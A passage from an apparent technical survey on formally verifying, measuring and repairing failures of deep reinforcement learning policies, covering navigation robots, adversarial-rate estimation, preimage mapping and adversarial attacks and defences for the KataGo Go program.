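| Reinforce (a policy-gradient method) | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| PPO (a method that limits the size of each policy update) | 64 | 63 | 53 |

Marabou found a counterexample for each of the others. In total, 752 of the 780 policies broke at least one collision rule. Their success rates suggest that these policies don't crash often. A counterexample shows that at least one bad input exists, but not how much of the input set is bad or how often the robot would encounter a bad input. Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical robot, and report that those the verifier had flagged behaved badly there too.

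On the same collision rules, the verifier found violations in 2,126 queries, while a gradient-based search found them in only 1,421. A tester who relied on the gradient search would have missed a third of the violations, even though the networks had only 32 hidden units.

A policy that never drives forward would pass every collision rule. To detect overcautious policies, Amir and colleagues used the verifier to find how close an obstacle ahead could be before the policy would no longer drive forward. They repeated the query with different distances until they knew this limit to within a centimetre, which usually took a few minutes. Only two of the 780 policies passed all the safety checks, which included checks for endless turning, and one of the two policies needed twice as much clear space as the other before it would drive forward.

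### A parking agent in CARLA

A verifier adds little if the input set contains only one point. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou on an agent that parks a simulated car in CARLA with a 96 percent success rate. The agent receives 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals from each of the last five frames, so it has over 300 inputs.

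Bellotti and colleagues chose three risky moments and defined two dangerous outputs for each. For example, a car between two parked vehicles must not combine a throttle of at least 0.9 with a sharp turn. In Marabou's checks, the agent produced none of the six dangerous outputs. But the inputs seem to have been three recorded observations from successful runs, so running the network once on each would have given the same information. They leave ranges of inputs to future work. The rules are also narrow, since a throttle of 0.89 with the same turn would pass.

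Bellotti and colleagues then added random noise to the lidar readings 1,000 times at each noise level. For one rule, up to 11 percent of the noisy inputs produced the dangerous output. At higher noise levels, the car more often stayed still. This random test is useful, but it can't show that a given noise level is safe. To show that, the verifier would have to treat each lidar reading as a range.

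### What lies outside a proof

A proof applies to one property, one set of inputs and one set of weights. In the worked example, the proof for x₁ up to 0.5 doesn't cover x₁ = 0.9, where y can reach 1.8. If a faulty sensor reports 1.2, the input is outside the square.

Further training can also undo a property that held before, so a retrained policy needs a new proof. Amir and colleagues compared copies of the same policy saved at different stages of training and checked whether they could turn in full circles forever. In 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and 1 with PPO, a later copy lost a property that an earlier copy had satisfied.

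A proof about single decisions also does not cover what happens over several steps. A robot can obey every collision rule and still alternate between left and right turns forever without reaching its target. Amir and colleagues looked for this loop by linking two copies of the network, and found it in all 260 DDQN policies and 214 of the 260 PPO policies. These queries usually took minutes, while queries about turning in full circles, which linked twelve copies, usually took hours. Nearly a tenth of all their queries reached the 12-hour limit, and all of those were about full circles.

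When a policy has memory, as a recurrent network does, its action depends on both the current observation and a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has observed so far. Verifying even a single decision therefore requires knowing which hidden states can occur. Marzari and colleagues explain that current methods usually use a larger set that is easier to describe. Some states in that set don't correspond to any possible history, so the verifier may return a counterexample that could never arise, or fail to prove a property that holds.

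Transformers, the networks behind most language models, take in a history of varying length instead of keeping a recurrent state. Some of their operations can't be split into a few linear cases, as a ReLU can. The developers of α,β-CROWN say their software can propagate bounds through transformers, but Marzari and colleagues conclude that existing methods have difficulty scaling to transformer policies and representing their dependence on history.

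## Measuring how large the adversarial regions are and where they lie

Amir and colleagues' verifier found counterexamples for 752 of their 780 navigation policies, so its yes-or-no answers could not distinguish most of them from one another. To compare such policies, a tester has to measure how much of the domain each policy violates the property on.

### The Adversarial Rate

Let X be the input domain and Γ the set of inputs in X for which the network gives a forbidden output. Then

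Adversarial Rate = volume(Γ) / volume(X).

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced this measure, which they called the violation rate, in 2020 to help choose among policies with similar rewards. If a task has several properties, they average the rates.

The two-sensor network from the last section is small enough to work out by hand. Its speed y must stay below 1.8. While h₂ is zero, y = 2x₁ − x₂, which reaches 1.8 when x₁ is at least 0.9 + x₂/2. Once h₂ is positive, y = 2 − 3x₂, which is at least 1.8 when x₂ is at most 1/15. The violating inputs therefore fill a four-sided patch in the corner at (1, 0). Its parallel sides are 1/10 and 1/15 long and lie 1/15 apart, so its area is

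1/15 × (1/10 + 1/15)/2 = 1/180.

The square has area 1, so the Adversarial Rate is 0.56 percent. The chance that 100 uniformly random inputs all miss the patch is (179/180)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.57.

### Counting by splitting

ProVe computes the rate by splitting the domain into boxes. It sets aside the boxes it proves safe, adds up the volumes of those where it proves every input is a violation, and splits each remaining box in half. For example, when x₁ is between 31/32 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 1/32, interval arithmetic gives a speed of at least 1.84. Every input in that box breaks the limit, so the box adds 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent, to the total.

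When the boxes are 1/1,024 wide, the edge of the patch still crosses 171 of them, which remain undecided. If the verifier decides all the others correctly, the violating boxes add up to 0.548 percent and the undecided ones to 0.016 percent, so the true rate lies between 0.548 and 0.564 percent. This precision takes little compute with two inputs, but cutting each of Jumping World's eight inputs as finely would give up to 2⁸⁰ boxes, or about 10²⁴.

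Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, describe an exact method for counting the inputs that violate a property, which works with any complete verifier. For each box of inputs, the verifier checks whether any input violates the property and whether any satisfies it. If both exist, the method splits the box. On random networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, the count took between three and four hours with two input variables and had not finished after 24 hours with five.

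They also prove that the problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof reuses the 3-SAT construction from the last section. Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to one violating input, so a fast way to count violating inputs would also count the solutions of every 3-SAT puzzle. (The proof counts inputs at a fixed resolution, since isolated points have no volume.)

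### Estimating the rate

Because exact counting is so slow, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues also propose a randomised method, CountingProVe. One run works like this:

1. Sample some violating inputs from the current box.
2. Cut the box at their median along one input, so that about half of them fall on each side.
3. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the exact counter can finish the remaining box in a fraction of a second.
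5. Multiply the violating volume in that box by 2ˢ, where s is the number of cuts, and then by a safety factor 2^(−β).

If three cuts leave a box whose violating inputs fill 0.5 percent of the original domain, the estimate before the safety factor is 8 × 0.5 = 4 percent. A poor cut makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because every violating input has the same chance, 1/2ˢ, of remaining in the box after s random choices. With the safety factor, the average estimate is 2^(−β) times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a run overestimates the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β).

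CountingProVe returns the lowest estimate from t runs, which is too high only if every run was too high. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the chance of that is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 percent, so the result is a reliable lower bound. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs and subtracting the result from 1 gives an upper bound. (The paper gives 99 percent confidence for the two bounds together, but each can fail separately, so the guarantee is about 98.4 percent.)

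The method is weak when the violation rate is low. Corsi and colleagues put the limit at about 1 percent, and recheck lower results with ProVe or Marabou. The safety factor explains much of this weakness. Even if a network has no violations, the factor reduces its estimated safe rate from 100 to 98.6 percent, which leaves an upper bound of 1.4 percent on the violation rate. A smaller β would tighten this bound, but it would take more runs to reach the same confidence.

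Marzari, Corsi and colleagues propose using these rates to pick the safest of several networks. On five of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, CountingProVe took about four hours per network and returned intervals such as 0.45 to 5.01 percent and 2.35 to 5.22 percent. All five intervals contain 3 percent, so they don't show which network is safest.

For the rate alone, random sampling looks like the better choice. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 106,000 uniformly random inputs give the rate to within half a percentage point with 99 percent confidence, whatever the network and however many inputs it has. Running a network of this size on that many samples takes seconds. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the difficulty lies in getting a small relative error when the rate is tiny. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable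 Probabilistic Guarantees*, note that no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee even a constant-factor approximation unless P = NP. Sampling has the same difficulty. If one input in a billion violates the property, estimating the rate with a 10 percent error takes about 100 billion samples, and only a verifier can distinguish such a rate from zero.

### Mapping the regions

The tester also can't locate the violations from a rate. Locating them requires a description of Γ itself, usually a list of boxes. Researchers call the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs a preimage, and three methods approximate it.

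- **PREMAP.** Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *PREMAP*, use straight-line bounds on the network to find regions that certainly lie inside the preimage and regions that certainly contain it. They tighten both by splitting inputs and units.
- **ε-ProVe.** This method, from the paper on enumerating safe regions, replaces proven output bounds with the lowest and highest outputs among n random inputs from a box. If all n inputs are safe, then at least a share R of the box is safe, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. This is the same calculation as for a test record without failures. For R = 99.5 percent and 99.9 percent confidence, n is about 1,380.
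- **RF-ProVe.** Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, label 20,000 random inputs and train many shallow decision trees on them. Each tree cuts the domain into boxes. The method collects the boxes that contain only target inputs, and tests each with fresh samples unless it already holds enough. Without this test, the error for a Lunar Lander policy was 3.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

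The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares the three. In the table, coverage is the share of the preimage that the returned regions contain, and error is the share of the returned regions that lies outside the preimage. The region counts come from the RF-ProVe paper. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and in Dubins Rejoin an aircraft must rejoin a formation.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
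|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cart Pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| Cart Pole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cart Pole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunar Lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
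| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

An exact method needed 6,352 seconds for VCAS and could not handle the other networks. The small differences in coverage mean little, because the methods stop at a preset target of 90 percent for VCAS and Dubins Rejoin and 75 percent for the other two. Two methods missed the target only in Dubins Rejoin. RF-ProVe's main advantage is its short list of boxes, which is easier to read. PREMAP is the slowest of the three, but its regions contain no wrong inputs.

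These results provide little evidence about rare violations. The survey describes the mapped sets as unsafe, but the original experiments mapped where a policy chooses a particular action, such as pushing the cart one way. Such sets are much larger than a typical adversarial region. If a region fills 0.05 percent of the domain, about ten of RF-ProVe's 20,000 random inputs will fall in it, which is very few to fit a map to.

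Using sampled boxes as proof of safety has a similar problem. A box that is 99.5 percent safe can still contain an adversarial region that fills the other 0.5 percent, and the Jumping World agents below have Adversarial Rates much lower than 0.5 percent.

### Collisions near the violating inputs

Corsi and colleagues applied the Adversarial Rate to agents that looked safe in ordinary tests. They trained Jumping World agents from five random seeds, which set a network's initial weights, and saved each agent at five points in training. None of the resulting 25 agents collided in its 500 test episodes. ProVe still found violating inputs, with Adversarial Rates between 0.05 and 0.09. These must be percentages, because the same measure exceeds 1 for the navigation robot, which a proportion cannot do.

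The agents collided in 1.1 to 2.1 percent of episodes that started from states near the violating inputs, but in none of 500 ordinary episodes. Collisions were still rare, so the bad inputs are sparse even there.

According to the paper, only agents with success rates of at least 95 percent were kept, but its first table lists rates from 91 to 95 percent. This weakens the claim that the agents were fully competent only slightly, because none of their unsuccessful episodes ended in a collision.

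The second task used the wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4. Its policy takes 15 lidar readings and the target's angle and distance as inputs, and has two hidden layers of 64 units. Corsi and colleagues trained some policies with PPO and others with TD3, which learns to estimate the value of each action. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training and seed | Success | Collisions, ordinary starts | Adversarial Rate | Collisions, starts near violating inputs |
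|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 0 | 95 | 2 | 1.4 | 23 |
| PPO, 1 | 94 | 1 | 1.9 | 17 |
| PPO, 2 | 94 | 2 | 2.8 | 21 |
| PPO, 3 | 98 | 1 | 2.1 | 20 |
| PPO, 4 | 95 | 1 | 0.8 | 19 |
| TD3, 0 | 98 | 2 | 6.5 | 34 |
| TD3, 1 | 96 | 1 | 1.0 | 12 |
| TD3, 2 | 95 | 1 | 2.1 | 19 |
| TD3, 3 | 98 | 1 | 4.5 | 26 |

Starting near a violating input made collisions about 10 to 26 times as frequent. Success rates were a poor guide to this risk, since the two TD3 policies with the highest success rates also had the highest Adversarial Rates.

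The four TD3 policies rank in the same order by Adversarial Rate as by collisions near violating inputs, but among the five PPO policies the correlation between the two measures is only 0.07. A larger violating volume doesn't necessarily mean more collisions near violating inputs, so a tester should measure both.

The comparison also does not prove that the violating decisions caused all the extra collisions. Readings near a violating input usually mean that an obstacle is close, and starting close to obstacles is harder for any policy. A fair control would start the robot equally close to obstacles but away from the violating inputs. The transfer test described below comes close to this control.

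### Volume is not probability

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues say that the violation rate estimates the probability of an unsafe action. That is true only if inputs arrive uniformly at random from the domain. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli had warned in 2020 that the rate is not the probability of a violation in normal operation, because some states occur much more often than others. The probability of a wrong decision in use depends on the visitation distribution d:

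P(wrong decision) = the total of d(x) over all x in Γ.

The Adversarial Rate can be higher or lower than the share of the time the limit is broken in operation. Suppose the two sensors in the small network normally give similar readings. Inputs then almost never fall in the violating corner, which requires x₁ to be at least 0.9 and x₂ to be at most 0.067. But suppose the second sensor breaks and always reports 0, while the first still varies evenly between 0 and 1. The speed breaks the limit whenever x₁ is at least 0.9, which is 10 percent of the time, or 18 times the Adversarial Rate.

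The Jumping World results show the same gap in a trained policy. Each agent made about 120,000 decisions in testing. If the safety rule covered only a tenth of them, spread evenly over the tested inputs, Adversarial Rates of 0.05 to 0.09 percent would mean about 6 to 11 violations per agent on average, each one a collision. None of the 25 agents collided, so they probably visit their adversarial regions much less often than the volumes suggest.

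The rate also depends on the box. If the tester restricts x₂ in the small network to values below 0.5, the same patch fills twice the share of the box and the rate doubles to 1.11 percent. When a box has many inputs, even a wide region fills little of it. A region that spans 60 percent of the range of each of the robot's 17 inputs fills 0.6¹⁷, or 0.017 percent, of the box. Two policies' rates are comparable on the same box, but a rate of 2 percent on one box is not necessarily worse than 1 percent on another.

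A map helps here because the tester can reuse it with any distribution of observations. The tester can count how many observations in a real log fall inside the violating boxes, then repeat the count with a log from a faulty sensor or a different building. If none do, the true rate may still be above zero, and the 3/N rule from the section on sampling gives an approximate upper bound.

### Where the regions lie

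Corsi and colleagues computed the violation rate in each Jumping World cell and drew heat maps for the five best seeds, which shared the same algorithm and settings and had no recorded collisions. The maps differed considerably in how many violations they showed and where these were concentrated.

All five agents faced the same environment, so the differences between their maps must come from the initial weights and the random course of training. Corsi and colleagues also rule out the environment, but they argue that it places obstacles uniformly and that all cells are equally difficult. The cells aren't quite equal, since a target can lie in any direction from a central cell but not from a corner. Each map shows only the two position inputs and combines all obstacle patterns and targets, so two agents with similar maps could still fail in different situations.

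The regions also move as training continues. Corsi and colleagues mapped an agent at updates 440, 460, 480 and 500, when its performance had levelled off. Over those four maps, the rate in one cell of the bottom row fell from 0.069 to 0.046, 0.030 and then 0.029, while the rate in a cell at the right-hand edge rose from 0.003 to 0.013, 0.026 and then 0.033. The change looks more like a steady drift, although they describe it as drastic. The map from update 440 was misleading by update 500, even though performance had shown little visible change.

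### Network size and activation function

Larger networks had higher Adversarial Rates in both tasks. The table gives the average and spread, in percent, for the four best policies of each size.

| Hidden layers × units | Jumping World | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.69 ± 1.35 |
| 4 × 128 | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 2.14 ± 1.03 |
| 4 × 256 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 2.52 ± 1.58 |
| 6 × 256 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 4.59 ± 0.73 |

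Corsi and colleagues conclude that smaller networks may be preferable for safety-critical tasks. The difference between the smallest and largest networks is fairly convincing, even with only four policies per size. But in robot navigation, the three smaller sizes overlap so much that their order could be due to chance. Depth and width also increase together across all the sizes, so the experiment can't show which one matters.

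The measurement method could contribute to the trend. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues point out that counting with an incomplete verifier can overestimate violations. ProVe leaves some small boxes undecided, and output bounds tend to be looser for larger networks. If the count included undecided boxes, larger networks would look worse than they are. Uniform random sampling, which needs no bounds, would be a quick way to check this.

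The activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit, had no consistent effect. Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU, had the lowest average rate in Jumping World (0.02 percent) but the highest in robot navigation (2.84 percent). Tanh, an S-shaped function, had the highest in Jumping World (0.11 percent) and the lowest in navigation (1.05 percent). Policies with sigmoid units did not reach the required success rate. The ReLU agents in this comparison averaged 0.05 percent in Jumping World, while the smallest ReLU networks in the table above averaged 0.09 percent. If both groups used the same basic network, the rate varies as much between batches of agents as it does between some network sizes.

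### Why some weaknesses transfer and others don't

Corsi and colleagues also tested whether navigation policies share their adversarial regions. They started four PPO policies near the violating inputs of a fifth, the one with seed 0. The four policies collided in 2, 2, 3 and 1 percent of episodes, about as often as in ordinary tests. They had collided in 17 to 21 percent of episodes when started near their own violating inputs. Starting close to an obstacle is therefore not enough to cause the extra collisions, and the seed 0 policy's adversarial regions seem to be specific to it.

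The encircled-group attack on KataGo also works against several separately developed Go programs. Lin and colleagues likewise found that agents trained with different algorithms failed in the same parts of the input domain.

Whether policies fail in the same places may depend on what causes the errors. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so Go programs may all lack experience with them. The shared failures that Lin and colleagues reported lay where the task is hardest, which is where any imperfect policy is likely to fail first. The navigation rules are easy to follow throughout their input boxes, so the locations of the errors may depend on the random initial weights and on chance in training.

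A tester could check whether missing experience produces shared weaknesses by training several navigation policies in environments without narrow passages and then mapping their violations. If it does, the maps should overlap in narrow passages and differ elsewhere.

The way researchers tested transfer may also explain part of the contrast. Corsi and colleagues reused specific inputs, while the human expert who beat Leela Zero could adapt the attack to a new opponent. Navigation policies might share a weakness, such as misjudging obstacles slightly to one side, without sharing the exact readings that trigger it. Running a new search in each policy, starting from seed 0's violating inputs, would be a fairer comparison with Go.

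Measuring the overlap directly would take even less computation. The policies with seeds 2 and 3 have Adversarial Rates of 2.8 and 2.1 percent. If their adversarial regions were unrelated, both policies would violate the rules on about 0.028 × 0.021, or 0.06 percent, of the domain. A million uniformly random inputs would include about 590 such cases, so a count in the thousands would be clear evidence of a shared weakness that the collision test missed.

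## Repairing the policy and testing the repair

A tester who knows where a policy fails can pick a better policy, train the existing one further, or check its actions while it runs. Changing the network's weights to correct one region also changes its output elsewhere, so a repair can remove the known failures and introduce new ones.

### Choosing among trained policies

The simplest option is to train many policies and keep one that passes verification. Amir and colleagues found two such policies among their 780. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks, and none was safe on the whole input domain. In one of the tasks, Particle World, an agent has to reach a target on a two-dimensional grid without hitting anything. The five best agents succeeded in 91 to 97 percent of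 episodes and never collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found violations in all five.

The size of the input sets probably explains part of the difference. Amir and colleagues' collision rules cover small boxes of readings with an obstacle close by, and a policy is more likely to obey a rule in a small box than across all inputs. The 100 trials were also too few to be informative. They could only rule out collision rates above about 3 percent, and the same five agents collided 0.21 to 0.62 percent of the time in a later comparison.

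If no candidate passes, the tester can still keep the one with the lowest violation rate. But training hundreds of candidates is practical only for small networks. Training KataGo's May 2024 network, for example, took about 41,500 days of computation on a V100 graphics processor.

### Retraining on the failures found

Kang and colleagues repaired their BipedalWalker agent with the failures that each fuzzer found in 12 hours. For each repair, they combined 10,000 steps from failed episodes with 90,000 from the agent's original training. They sampled each failure step ten times as often as each original step, so failure steps made up slightly more than half of the training examples. They then fuzzed the repaired agent for another 12 hours and ran it from 1,000 held-out random starting conditions.

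The table shows how many failures three of the search methods found after each repair. The last two columns convert the reported percentages into numbers of held-out starts. "New" means the original agent had succeeded from that start.

| Failures used for the repair | Random testing | MDPFuzz | QDFuzz | Held-out failures | New among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 4,399 | 8,952 | 2,418 | 16 | – |
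| Random testing | 4,044 | 6,763 | 1,179 | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 3,927 | 7,203 | 983 | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 6,502 | 11,291 | 1,023 | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | 5,613 | 10,323 | 2,487 | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 3,629 | 8,353 | 496 | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | 5,062 | 11,702 | 1,414 | 19 | 15 |

After the agent was repaired using failures found by QDFuzz, QDFuzz found 41.5 percent fewer failures, but MDPFuzz found 31 percent more than in the original agent and random testing found 15 percent more. When each of the other fuzzers was rerun on the agent repaired with its own failures, it found 0 to 19.5 percent fewer. The QDFuzz repair therefore looks best if the tester reruns only the fuzzer that supplied the failures.

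The SeqDivFuzz repair was the only one that reduced the failures found by all six methods, although SeqDivFuzz had supplied the fewest failures. The reductions ranged from 2 to 80 percent. (The paper's text gives 17.5 percent as the smallest, but its table contains lower figures.) Kang and colleagues suggest that the repair transfers well because SeqDivFuzz discards redundant tests. They don't report how much these figures vary, so some of the ranking may be due to chance.

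On the held-out starts, each repair fixed 10 to 14 of the 16 original failures and introduced 9 to 20 new ones. Comparing only the totals would miss most of this change. After the MDPFuzz repair, for example, the total fell from 16 to 13, but 9 of the 13 were new. The totals are also too small to show whether any of the repairs made the agent more or less reliable overall.

Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, use failures during training to choose where later episodes start. Like CROP, their method draws a small box around the state just before each unsafe event and merges similar boxes. Each new episode starts inside one of these boxes with probability ε, and otherwise from a uniformly random state. ε begins at 1 and falls steadily to a chosen minimum, so the agent doesn't spend all its training on past failures.

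This applies Kakade and Langford's advice about starting states, with the extra starts chosen to target known failures. Marzari and colleagues prove that mixing in these starts preserves the worst-case guarantee on improvement of TRPO, an established policy-gradient method. The guarantee covers the return but not the safety rule, so they also used a verifier to measure violations in the navigation task. They report better adherence to safety rules and more efficient learning in simulated locomotion, power-grid control and navigation.

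The method needs a simulator that can start from any state. Like CROP, it learns only from accidents during training, but a tester could also add boxes from a verifier's map of violations. The map would need regular updates because the violating regions move as training continues.

### Three defences for KataGo

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against the encircled-group attack by training new adversaries against each defended program.

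KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions that contain the attack. These were 0.08 percent of games at first and later grew to a few tenths of a percent, as players found other versions of the attack. Tseng and colleagues attacked the network that was strongest at the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024.

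The second defence trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had beaten. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, learns a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move.

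In the table, the compute column gives the adversary's total training as a share of the defended program's. (For the original attack, this is 10 percent, while Wang and colleagues' own estimate was 14.)

| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 network | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
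| December 2023 network | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 network | Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | New attack with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 network | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
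| After nine rounds | New, from an early copy of the original | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | New, from the finished original | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The paper's introduction gives higher win rates of 92 percent against the first defence and 90 percent against the second, without stating how much search KataGo used.)

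The defences worked well against the attacks used to train them. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for this research, reports that the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games even without search. After further training, that adversary won nearly half its games against the same network when the network searched with 4,096 visits. The program from the nine-round defence beat every earlier adversary in the series but lost to new ones.

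Most of the new attacks still capture a ring of stones, but they vary the ring's size or the shape of the small group inside it. These differences barely matter to a human, who can defend against every version by capturing the inner group in time. The gift attack is a different kind of exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones to set up a recapture of one, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

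The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more. The 81 percent attack won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, and the 91 percent attack also failed against deeper search. The final adversary of the series still won 42 percent at 65,536 visits, though it took more compute. The compute column somewhat overstates the attackers' advantage, because the defended program's total includes years of ordinary training. The nine rounds added about 6,600 processor-days, and the 81 percent attack took 1,401, about a fifth as many.

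This defence also reduced KataGo's strength in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66 percent of games against the defended one, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had accepted this risk when they used far more adversarial games than KataGo's developer did.

The transformer result is mainly evidence about the cause of the weakness. The original adversary, which loses to human amateurs, won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer without any adjustment, so convolution can't be the source. The result is weaker evidence that attacks take little compute, because the adversary's extra training took about 410 processor-days, compared with 563 for the whole transformer program.

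Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation, but that none of the defences withstands an adversary trained against it. They suspect that self-play causes this weakness. They suggest, among other things, training against many more attacks, which requires a way to find them with less computation. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

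### KataGo since 2024

*ResTNet* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one Go network and reports a large reduction in the original adversary's success. Tseng and colleagues describe the network as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of ring positions from Wang and colleagues' study. Because the adversary and positions are fixed, these evaluations test only the old attack, which KataGo's defended networks also resist.

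No one seems to have published results for a new adversary trained against a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat at tasks, uses KataGo 1.18.2 as an opponent, with a network of the same design as the December 2023 and May 2024 versions. It shows only that this design is still in use, because it doesn't test the ring attack.

Later training may have closed the gap, but the earlier results give little reason to assume so. The best new attack at 4,096 visits won 47 percent of games against the May 2023 network, 65 percent against the December 2023 network and 75 percent against the May 2024 network. The adversaries were different, so the rise doesn't prove that KataGo got easier to beat, but a year of additional defensive training produced no visible improvement at that level of search.

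### Training against altered observations

Retraining on failed episodes doesn't directly address small changes to the observations in ordinary situations. Oikarinen and colleagues designed a training method for this problem, RADIAL, which uses the same kind of output bounds as a verifier. It minimises

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · adversarial loss,

where κ is between 0 and 1. Ordinary training has κ = 1, and a lower κ gives more weight to robustness at the expense of ordinary performance.

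For an agent that scores each action, the adversarial loss measures how far the possible scores of different actions overlap. Let a be the action taken and y an alternative with a lower score, and let D be the difference between their scores on the true observation. Interval arithmetic gives the lowest score L(a) and the highest score U(y) over all permitted alterations. The alternative then adds

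D · max(0, U(y) − L(a) + D/2)

to the loss. The D/2 term requires a margin between the two ranges, and multiplying by D makes the loss small when the actions are nearly equally good.

Suppose a robot turns left with a score of 1.0, which an altered reading could reduce to 0.7. Driving forward scores 0.4 but could reach 0.8, so it adds 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.24. Turning right scores 0.98 and could reach 1.2. Its overlap is larger, but it adds only about 0.01 because turning right by mistake would lower the score by only 0.02.

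In Atari games and simulated robot control, Oikarinen and colleagues report that policies trained with RADIAL resisted perturbations up to five times as strong better than earlier methods did, and that training was 2 to 10 times as efficient as with one of those methods. They don't call RADIAL a certified defence, however, because it provides no certificate for unseen inputs. Its loss also averages only over states from training, so it can't correct failures like the Amidar agent's on boards with a filled segment.

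The same limit applies to Li and colleagues' 2025 method, which also has to learn from sampled states.

### Constrained training

A designer can also make safety a separate requirement during training. Constrained reinforcement learning assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe action and maximises the return while keeping the expected total cost C(π) below a limit l. Many algorithms do this by maximising

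J(π) − λ · (C(π) − l)

and adjusting the weight λ as they go. If the cost is above the limit, λ rises and safety matters more. If it is below, λ falls, eventually to zero.

This lets the designer set a limit instead of guessing the right penalty. But the limit applies to an average over the agent's own episodes, which can hide rare failures just as the return does. Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 episodes and the agent enters a bad region once in 10,000. Even if every visit ends in a collision, the region accounts for only 1 percent of the allowed collisions. Once the overall collision rate is below the limit, λ can fall to zero, which removes the penalty for collisions.

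Marzari and colleagues point out that setting the limit close to zero may produce a policy that no longer does its task. They combined constrained training with restarts near earlier violations, which at least makes the agent practise in those regions. In their study of adversarial inputs, Corsi and colleagues say that training-based methods improve safety only in expectation.

### Overriding the policy at run time

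If further training can't remove the failures, another program can monitor the policy and intervene. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise, from 25 steps of observations and actions, BipedalWalker episodes that end in a fall. Accuracy was above 95 percent in most tests, including tests on failures found by other fuzzers, and most false alarm rates were below 1 percent.

These accuracy figures are high partly because only about 30 percent of the examples were failures, so a classifier that never predicted a failure would be 70 percent accurate. The classifier trained on random-testing failures was 93.2 percent accurate on CureFuzz's failures with almost no false alarms, so it missed about 22 percent of the falls. The failed examples were also the last 25 steps before the fall, while the successful ones came from random points in an episode. The classifier may therefore be recognising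 a robot that is already falling, when it is too late to help.

False alarms also add up over an episode. A 300-step walk contains 12 separate 25-step windows. If the windows are independent and each has a 0.24 percent chance of a false alarm, about 28 in 1,000 episodes would raise at least one, compared with 16 real failures.

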